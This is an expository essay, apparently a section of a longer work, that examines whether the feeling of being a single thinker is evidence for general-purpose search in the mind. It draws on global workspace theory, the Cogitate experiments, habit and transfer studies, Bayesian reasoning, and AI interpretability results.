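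1. Hearing areas process both voices at once. Some cells represent the friend's words and others the sound of the name, but so far the person is aware only of the story.
2. The signal for the name has to be strong enough, and last long enough, to reach the workspace network. Attention amplifies it because the name matters to its owner.
3. The workspace cells that represent the name excite one another until their activity sustains itself. This is called ignition. At the same time they inhibit the cells that represent other things, which prevents two ignitions at once, according to *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*. A very faint or brief sound may never ignite.
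4. The name is now available everywhere. Memory tries to place the voice, the movement system turns the head, and the language system prepares a question. The friend's last sentence is lost.

People don't always notice their own name when they are attending to something else. In 1995 Noelle Wood and Nelson Cowan had people repeat words played to one ear while a voice in the other ear occasionally said the listener's name. Only about a third noticed.

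The person at the party experiences the story, then the name, then a worry about what the stranger is saying. A different specialist may have produced each of these, but they arrive one at a time and reach the same memory and the same speech system. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* attributes the experience of a stream to the inhibition of competing inputs. Even *What if consciousness is not an emergent property of the brain?*, which is critical of such theories, grants that this inhibition would allow unified experience.

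Planning a holiday and repairing a spreadsheet could likewise rely on separate specialized processes, one for places and one for formulas, that take turns using the shared workspace. The person would notice a single succession of thoughts. This would explain the feeling of unity without assuming a single general reasoner. But like Cosmides and Tooby's comparison with a president's briefings, it is also compatible with one.

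### Doing two things at once

People have trouble taking in two things at once, even when each is easy by itself. In a typical experiment, letters appear one after another in the same place, about ten per second, and people look for two targets. They usually report the first but often miss the second if it comes about 200 to 500 milliseconds later, even though they can see it when they ignore the first. Psychologists call this the attentional blink.

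When the second target comes immediately after the first, about 100 milliseconds later, the blink often doesn't occur. People can then report both letters, though they sometimes get the order wrong. So the workspace can't be strictly limited to one item, unless the two letters enter it together as one item.

In another kind of experiment, people make two quick responses, such as pressing a key for a tone and naming a colour. The second response is slow if the signals come close together. Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds to perceive, 300 to decide and 100 to respond, and the brain can make only one of the decisions at a time. If the colour appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person has perceived it by 150 milliseconds but can't start deciding about it until 400, when the decision about the tone is finished. This delays the second response by 250 milliseconds. If the colour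 appears 150 milliseconds after the tone, the delay is 150 milliseconds, and if it appears after 300 or more, there is no delay. Real delays follow roughly this pattern and are often a few hundred milliseconds at the shortest intervals.

In the Collège de France lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) attributes both effects to the same bottleneck. The senses process the second signal immediately, but its ignition either has to wait, which delays the response, or fails, which produces the blink. The delay alone doesn't establish this, because it could come from a bottleneck in choosing responses rather than in consciousness. Long practice can also greatly shorten the delay, so the limit isn't fixed for every pair of tasks.

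People don't seem to notice the wait. In 2008 Corallo, Sackur, Dehaene and Sigman asked people to estimate how long each response had taken. When people did one task, their estimates followed their real response times closely. When they did two, their estimates included none of the extra delay. So if specialists have to queue for the workspace, a person could experience an unbroken series of thoughts without knowing there was a queue. This is further evidence against the access claim.

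### Evidence of ignition

If ignition happens, brain activity should jump when a stimulus becomes just strong enough to see, rather than grow steadily with the stimulus's strength. In an experiment from Dehaene's lecture, a digit appeared for 16 milliseconds and letters masked it 16 to 100 milliseconds later. Longer intervals made the digit easier to see. The earliest brain waves changed little as the interval grew, but a later wave, about 370 milliseconds after the digit, rose with the proportion of digits people reported seeing.

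Damage to the prefrontal cortex also affects what people see. Fifteen patients with such damage needed a longer interval before they saw digits. Even when they named the digits as accurately as healthy people did, they were less likely to say they had seen them. This is better evidence that the region contributes to awareness than a brain recording is, though the damage may have made the patients less confident in what they saw.

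The late wave turned out to be a poor sign of ignition. Someone who sees a digit and has to report it also makes a decision and remembers the answer, and either could produce the wave. Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed people masked faces, sometimes without asking for a report, and the late wave appeared only when people had to report. Dehaene accepts this result and points instead to a wave at 200 to 300 milliseconds, which rose sharply at the threshold of visibility even without a report. The theory had always predicted this sharp rise, but it becomes harder to test if its supporters can choose a new wave when the old one fails.

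### The Cogitate experiment

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a more demanding test. The Cogitate collaboration brought together supporters of workspace theory, supporters of the rival integrated information theory, and researchers committed to neither. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how much a network influences itself as a whole, and places it mainly at the back of the cortex. Both sides agreed on the predictions and the pass marks in advance, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

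The 256 participants saw clear images of faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while watching for a few targets. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 people with epilepsy. They used a third of the MRI and magnetic data to refine their analyses and tested the predictions on the rest.

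| Workspace prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The prefrontal cortex represents what kind of thing a person sees, even if it is irrelevant to the task | Held: activity at the implanted electrodes distinguished faces from objects about 70% of the time (chance is 50%) |
| It also represents details such as which way a face is turned | Mostly failed: only the magnetic recordings showed this, and barely above chance |
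| It responds briefly when an image appears | Held: the information about faces and objects lasted about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, however long the image stayed |
| It responds again when the image disappears | Failed: none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern |
| It briefly synchronises with areas specialised for faces or objects | Mixed: the planned measure found nothing at the predicted time, but an unplanned one did |

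The rival theory also failed a test. It predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised while people looked at an image, and they did not.

Dehaene replies that people had no reason to care when an image vanished and may already have been thinking about something else. He denies that a response then was a core prediction, and a passage he quotes from the project's 2023 protocol does make the prediction conditional on people consciously noticing the change. He also thinks the recordings were too coarse to pick up details in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues answer that the prefrontal cortex had responded strongly when the same images appeared, and that a blank screen is a clear change in what a person sees. Another defence, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, objects that every image was clearly visible,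 so the experiment couldn't test the theory's central claim about how conscious and unconscious processing differ.

### Results from 2026

Dehaene's lecture describes a 2026 experiment that tested his first reply. Alex Lepauvre, Dehaene and two colleagues had people respond to a sound while they watched images like those in the Cogitate study. The appearance of an image delayed the response to the sound, even if the image needed no response, but its disappearance made very little difference. This fits the brief prefrontal activity well. But the result shows how long people were conscious of the image only if the delay measures consciousness, as workspace theory assumes. A critic could say that people kept seeing the image after it stopped interfering with the other task.

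Hutchinson, Dehaene and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from three earlier experiments. Whenever people were aware of a picture, a briefly stable pattern of activity appeared after about 200 milliseconds, even if they didn't have to report it. Cohen and colleagues had found similar stability only when people did have to report, so it isn't settled whether the stability reflects awareness or reporting. In Cogitate's second experiment, people played a difficult video game and sometimes failed to notice faces or objects. In early results, their brain activity differed between seen and unseen images from about 200 milliseconds, well before anyone asked them for a report.

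*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (October 2026) argues that the Cogitate results show more about the limits of the measurements than about the theories. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen think such theories have not proved useful enough. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

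Most of this dispute is about where the workspace is and when it is active. The theory's explanation of the feeling of unity depends mainly on contents competing for a narrow channel. The published Cogitate experiment did not test this competition, because it showed people one image at a time. The attentional blink and dual-task delays are more direct evidence about it.

### Reasoning as a chain of broadcasts

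A workspace might join several specialists into something that reasons if one broadcast can trigger the next. Dehaene calls the workspace a "flexible router". In 2011 Ariel Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues described how such a router could carry out a mental program. Many learned rules compete at the same time to respond to the contents of the workspace. The rule that fits best wins and changes the contents, which starts the next competition.

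In 2009, Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene showed people a digit and asked them to add or subtract two, then judge whether the result was larger or smaller than five. People could do either step alone to some extent with a digit they had not consciously seen, but they could not chain the two. This supports Gilhooly's view that unconscious work can't follow a long series of subgoals. Even with visible digits, the chaining was imperfect, because people began comparing the original digit with five before they had finished adding or subtracting.

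Kaj Sotala's *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* applies the same idea to deliberate thought. On this account, slow reasoning is the work of fast, automatic processes, not a separate intellect. These processes pass results to one another through working memory, which keeps a few items available for use. Sotala adds in *Dual Process Theory (System 1 & System 2)* that "System 1" covers many different processes and that there may be no single System 2 either.

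Benito's search for beds might go like this:

1. The workspace holds the goal, beds for thirteen people, and memory responds with the hostel.
2. The broadcast of "hostel" prompts memory to supply a fact, that it has eight beds.
3. A process that handles numbers compares eight with thirteen and finds that five people are left over.
4. "Beds for five" enters the workspace as a subgoal, and memory responds with a colleague's flat.

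This is a search, and it is retargetable because the goal is one of the workspace's contents. If the goal were replaced with "books abroad by Christmas", the same cycle would become a search for couriers. The workspace and the specialists could therefore carry out a retargetable search together even if none of them could alone.

The cycle would probably be fast enough. If a broadcast takes 300 to 500 milliseconds, a person could have two or three a second. The chess player who considered 64 positions in almost 17 minutes spent about 16 seconds on each, enough for more than thirty broadcasts per position.

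Storage is a bigger problem. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* objects that the workspace holds too little information, for too short a time, to solve complex problems. Benito's original goal must be stored somewhere while "hostel" occupies the workspace. Dehaene thinks contents can persist in a silent form and become active again later, and people can also write a list or look back at the chessboard. The search then also depends on memory outside the workspace.

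Something also has to determine which content enters the workspace next. *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)*, a post on a philosophy blog, proposes that the brain evaluates unattended sights and memories for relevance to current goals and values, and that these then compete to enter the workspace. If so, Benito couldn't observe why the hostel came to mind. Because of his wishes, welcome considerations might also enter more easily than unwelcome ones, so the cycle could accept any goal without being neutral between goals.

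Whether such a system would make the unity claim true is partly a matter of definition. The same workspace would take part in solving every kind of problem, but the specialists would do the remembering, adding and judging. Someone with a poor specialist for numbers would reason badly about costs but well about people. The search could be no more general than the specialists available to it.

### From one stream to one thinker

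Thoughts can arrive in a single stream without seeming to come from a single thinker. Radio listeners hear one voice at a time without supposing that the station has only one presenter. To explain the feeling of a single reasoner, workspace theory needs an addition, perhaps a self-model that represents the workspace's contents as the person's own thoughts.

The theory is also mainly about access, meaning which contents can guide speech, memory and action. *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* quotes Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who "postulate" that this availability is what people experience as a conscious state. Experimenters can find out whether a name reached someone's memory and speech, but that alone doesn't show whether it felt like part of one continuous stream.

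Experience may not be a continuous stream. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, who both took part in Cogitate, argue that consciousness research has gone wrong by assuming that it is. They suggest experience may be more like ragtime, with uneven rhythms and offbeat notes. If they are right, a theory of unity has to explain why people believe their experience is continuous.

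Even a close match between a narrow workspace and the feeling of unity would not show that one causes the other. In 1994 Harold Pashler, Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues gave split-brain patients two tasks, one for each hemisphere, and the second response was still late. This fits the patients' reports that they feel like one person. But it is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the workspace is made of long fibres in the cortex, because the operation had cut the main connection between the hemispheres.

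A better test would change the bottleneck and see whether the feeling changed too. In 2007 Heleen Slagter and colleagues found that three months of intensive meditation reduced the attentional blink. Researchers could repeat this and also ask people how strongly they felt like a single thinker. If the blink shrank but the feeling stayed the same, the bottleneck would be a less likely cause. If both changed, meditation might have affected each separately. Researchers would therefore also need to reduce the bottleneck another way, such as having people practise two overlapping tasks for several weeks.

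## Restating the argument without introspection and testing it

If a shared workspace can make several reasoners feel like one, people may feel like a single thinker whether or not they are one. The argument for general-purpose search then has to rest on what people do and what happens in their brains. A version without introspection could go like this:

1. People often make workable plans for a goal they have never had before, without a period of trial and error.
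2. Their choices and mistakes match those of a process that compares options by how well each one serves the goal.
3. When only the goal changes, their choices soon change to suit it.
4. Injury to certain frontal and parietal regions makes people worse at unfamiliar problems in general.
5. So the brain probably contains a search process that takes its goal as an input and works on many kinds of problem.

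The first three premises are behavioural and the fourth is neural. Even if all four are true, the conclusion could be false, because a mind without such a process might satisfy them too.

### Three hypotheses

On the single-search hypothesis, one retargetable search does nearly all of a person's planning. On the many-skills hypothesis, a person has many learned skills, each suited to certain goals, and a self-model that represents them as one thinker. On the mixture hypothesis, people have a limited search process that accepts almost any goal, but learned skills supply most of the options and help judge them.

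| | Single search | Many skills | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new goal | People do well as soon as they understand the goal and the rules | People do well only if the goal resembles an old one | First attempts are sensible but shallow |
| A changed goal in a familiar setting | Little loss of skill | A large loss, with old responses persisting | People adapt if they have time, but old responses return when they hurry |
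| Transfer to other subjects | Wide | Narrow | General methods transfer, while subject-specific shortcuts don't |

The mixture is easy to defend after the fact, because its supporters can attribute every success to the search and every failure to the skills. It is testable only if it predicts when each will dominate, as it does for hurrying.

### Games nobody had played

To test the prediction about new goals, researchers need problems that people understand but haven't practised. For *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 121 two-player board games, most of them unfamiliar variations on tic-tac-toe. In one experiment, 302 people played a few of these games once each.

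The researchers compared the players' moves with three computer models. One moved at random. Another looked about five moves ahead and judged positions in a more sophisticated way. The third looked only one move ahead, scored each possible move by how far it advanced the player's own goal or blocked the opponent's, and usually picked a high-scoring one. This simple model best matched people's moves in 37 of 41 games. For games that people had only read about, its estimates of how each game would turn out explained 81% of the variation in people's average estimates, about as much as the noise in the data allowed.

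These results are good evidence for the first two premises, and they count against a version of the many-skills hypothesis in which each game needs its own practice. But every game involved placing pieces on a grid, and in most, players were trying to make a line. A person could have one skill for line-making games that takes each game's details as inputs, as a route finder takes a destination. Collins and colleagues say it is an open question whether their model's heuristics would extend to chess or to entirely different kinds of game.

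*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* reports that, in a gem-collecting puzzle, people's first plans best matched a planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the problem required, from one step to eight. A fixed habit would not produce this pattern, but people could have learned to recognise which puzzles needed more thought.

### When the goal changes

People can keep making a well-practised response after the rule that made it correct has changed. In *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, Hardwick and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols. One group practised 4,000 times over four days and another about 40 times. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. When people had to respond very quickly, the practised group pressed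 the old keys more often. When they had more than 0.6 seconds, the groups did equally well.

The mixture hypothesis predicts this result. But Hardwick's team changed only the means of reaching the goal, which was still to press the correct key. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, tested changes to both the means and the goal after 1,440 practice trials. When they reversed the correct responses, old responses returned under time pressure. When they instead told people that a reward had lost its value, so that responding for it would now lose them points, they did not find the same pattern.

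People may therefore find it easier to give up a goal than to relearn how to reach one. However, the experiments had only 29 and 28 participants. Also, people whose reward had lost its value only had to refrain from responding, while the others had to choose a different response.

A third experiment changed only the goal and left people free to choose. Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (*Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, 2025) had 38 people choose between four cities that held different numbers of three kinds of gem. Each round began with a price for each kind, which could be negative. The prices determined which city was most profitable, so changing them changed what people should look for. During training, the same two cities were always the best choices. The researchers then introduced new prices that made the other two slightly better.

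For example, with prices of 1, −1 and 1, the better of the two familiar choices was worth 120 − 50 + 110 = 180, while the best city was worth 90 − 80 + 190 = 200. People chose one of the familiar choices on 69% of these test rounds. When they did, they picked the better of the two 93% of the time, although these prices had not appeared during training and they got no feedback. Brain scans also showed activity related to the familiar choices in visual and prefrontal areas. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a similar result from an earlier study by Tomov and colleagues, in which people faced the new task only once.

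So the new goal did affect people's choices, but they mostly considered a short list of old solutions. This fits the mixture hypothesis better than the others. It doesn't rule out a more thorough search, because people had little reason to search further. Always choosing the better familiar city would have earned them an average of 165 per round, against a maximum of 180. They had also visited each of the other cities only about three times in a block of training, and may not have remembered what was there.

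### What transfers

The evidence on transfer is mixed. A student who learned to repeat 79 digits could still remember only about six letters, but people who learned a rule about sample sizes applied it to kinds of problems they had not practised. *Decomposing dynamical subprocesses for compositional generalization* reports that people can learn an abstract structure from one set of items and use it with new ones. Models that could not transfer what they had learned failed to reproduce this.

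Chess skill shows how narrow a shortcut can be. *Searching for Search* points out that chess masters remember positions as groups of pieces and lose their advantage over novices when the pieces are arranged at random, though later research found that a small advantage remains. The shortcut depends on a feature of the setting, the patterns that real games produce, but it could still serve many goals within chess, such as winning, forcing a draw or composing a puzzle.

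### How much the feeling of unity is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should shift the odds between two hypotheses. The new odds of the first hypothesis against the second are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence under the first, divided by its probability under the second. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose someone starts with even odds between a single search and many skills. They think people would feel like one reasoner with probability 0.9 if they had a single search, and 0.8 if they had many skills and a self-model. The feeling multiplies the odds of a single search by 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, which raises its probability from 50% to 53%. A behavioural result with probability 0.6 under a single search and 0.2 under many skills would triple the odds, raising the probability from 50% to 75%.

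| Evidence | Probability if single search | Probability if many skills | Starting odds | New odds | New probability of single search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of unity | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 to 1 | 1.125 to 1 | 53% |
| The same, but certain with a single search | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| The same, but unlikely with many skills | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Behavioural result | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
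| The same, but likelier with many skills | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| The same, for someone who starts out doubtful | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 to 4 | 0.75 to 1 | 43% |

The strength of the feeling as evidence depends mainly on how often people whose minds consist of many separate skills would also have it, and little on how confidently the single-search hypothesis predicts it. Someone who thinks the feeling is strong evidence has to argue that 0.8 is much too high a probability for people with many skills, because a self-model or a shared workspace would usually fail to produce the feeling. The behavioural evidence depends just as much on how likely people with many skills are to produce the same result, so a test is useful only if they would probably do something different.

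Asking more people doesn't help either, because their reports aren't independent. A self-model that makes one person feel unified would probably do the same for the others. Ten friends who all felt like single reasoners would raise the odds to 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.2 to 1, only if each report counted separately.

Including the mixture changes the final probabilities more than any of these adjustments. Suppose all three hypotheses start at one third, and the behavioural result has a probability of 0.6 under the mixture, as it does under a single search. The single-search and mixture hypotheses then rise to 43% each, and the many-skills hypothesis falls to 14%. Now suppose a second result shows that old responses return when people hurry, and that this has a probability of 0.2 under a single search and 0.6 under the other two. The mixture rises to 60%, and the others end at 20% each. Someone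 who left out the mixture would treat every success on a new goal as support for a single search.

### Whether search costs too much

Rohin Shah's objections to the argument don't involve introspection. He considers retargetable search a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and therefore unlikely without strong evidence. He also thinks search is less efficient than heuristics. A system that can carry out 10¹⁵ operations could compare ten plans, or perhaps a million, but not 10¹⁰⁰, so most of the work would be coming up with the few plans it compares.

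A simple calculation supports him. Suppose the quality of plans follows a bell curve and a planner can always tell which plan is best. On average, the best of 10 random plans is about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of a million is 4.9 better. For a planner with 100 plans, a skill that made every suggestion 2.4 standard deviations better would therefore help almost as much as considering 10,000 times as many plans. The same figures also support a commenter's reply to Shah that even a modest amount of search is worth having.

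In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), John Wentworth replies that a planner doesn't have to compare complete plans. It can generate its own heuristics by relaxing a problem (ignoring some of its constraints), and many heuristics work for more than one goal. For example, *Searching for Search* notes that nearly every long trip involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination.

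This shows that a general search could require little enough computation to be practical. But Leon Lang, commenting on Wentworth's post, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, because a planner must already understand a problem well to know which constraints to ignore. That understanding could come from learned skills specific to the subject. Shah's objection is therefore strong against a single search that does everything, but much weaker against a mixture of search and learned skills. The people in Collins and colleagues' experiments seem to have done very little searching, since their estimates of how a game would turn out varied about as much as if each person had imagined only five to seven games.

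### A chess engine with the wrong goal

A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gave a more concrete version of this objection. The chess program Stockfish combines search, which is retargetable, with highly specialised heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. If its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible, those heuristics and its stored endgame solutions would be useless. The commenter thought that finding new heuristics would probably require a separate learning process, and that without them the search would be far too slow to compete.

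One reply was that a general system need not be equally good at everything. The commenter had remarked that people are much better at seeking status than at building large iron cubes, though they can do both. Wentworth would add that some heuristics would survive the change. For example, the pieces would still move the same way, and noticing which ones are under attack would still be useful.

The objection shows that changing a goal can reduce performance, but not that the search can't be retargeted. Stockfish could still search for ways to keep its pawns, only less efficiently. To test this in people, researchers could reverse the goal of a familiar game. Some of Collins and colleagues' games did this by making the first player to complete a line lose, and their model fitted people's moves less well in those games. People may have had trouble reversing their usual heuristics, or they may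 have thought further ahead than the model did. To find out, researchers would also need to measure how well people played.

### Whether there are goals to change

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the idea that a separate part of the mind holds a goal. They defend goal reductionism, the view that describing a system as having a goal is just a way of summarising its behaviour. On this view, an AI system learns many heuristics that different situations activate, and people may then find it convenient to say that it wants something. They also argue that a separate goal is inefficient, because a system that has to be ready for any goal must keep information it doesn't currently need and can't specialise.

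They add that even an explicit goal may explain little of a system's behaviour. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose plans for an operation, and a second program picks the plan it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system's behaviour depends on the proposals as well as the selection. If the hospital asked for a huge number of proposals, an error in the second program might lead it to pick, for example, a plan in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

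Wentworth replied that their overall point was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans. He argued that someone can explain goals in terms of simpler things without reducing them to behaviour, for instance by identifying a goal with some mechanism inside the system. He also pointed out that evolution shaped whole organisms, yet they have distinct parts, so training a system as a whole doesn't prevent it from developing a separate goal. Belrose and Pope's side answered that "modularity" is too vague to be useful, and that the case for focusing on behaviour is much stronger for AI, because training directly makes some outputs more likely and others less so.

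The hospital example is also weaker evidence against retargetable search than it seems. If the hospital replaced the second program with one that estimated costs, the system would start choosing cheap plans. The system can be retargeted, but it can choose only from the plans that the language model proposes, much as people in the gem experiment mostly chose between familiar cities.

Goal reductionists can also accept the behavioural premises. If a player is told that completing a line now loses the game, and avoids lines from the first move, the instruction has changed their behaviour before any reward or punishment could. A reductionist could call this a learned skill of following instructions. But if that skill works for almost any instruction, and includes finding suitable ways to carry it out, it does what the argument says a retargetable search does. The remaining disagreement is about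 how the skill works inside the brain.

### Looking inside trained networks

With an artificial network, researchers can compare behaviour, reports and machinery directly. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, without the search program that normally runs alongside it. In a selected set of puzzles, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Interfering with activity related to that later move disrupted the network's choice of its next move. The interference test matters because, as *Searching for Search* warns, researchers can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues found plans inside a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and changed its behaviour by altering them. Each network had learned only one game,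 so neither result demonstrates general-purpose search.

Language models' descriptions of their own processing are sometimes wrong. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that one of the company's models added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. Later that year, Jack Lindsey inserted concepts into the activity of Anthropic's models, and the best of them detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a choice in particular ways, and found that the models could report those weights with some accuracy, which improved with practice. These results concern particular networks, and brains may differ from them.

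### Judging a new version of the argument

A reader who comes across another version of the argument can ask these questions:

1. Which premises would the writer lose if nobody could say what thinking feels like?
2. What would a person with many separate skills have done in the same situation?
3. Did the researchers change only the goal, or did they also change the rules, the subject or the time available?
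4. Did people have enough practice or feedback to learn a new skill during the test?
5. Do people's mistakes on different subjects suggest a shared method, or does the evidence include only their successes?
6. How different from one another were the problems?
7. Does the writer consider a mixture of search and skills, and say what result would count against it?
8. If the evidence comes from an AI system, does the writer give separate evidence about people?
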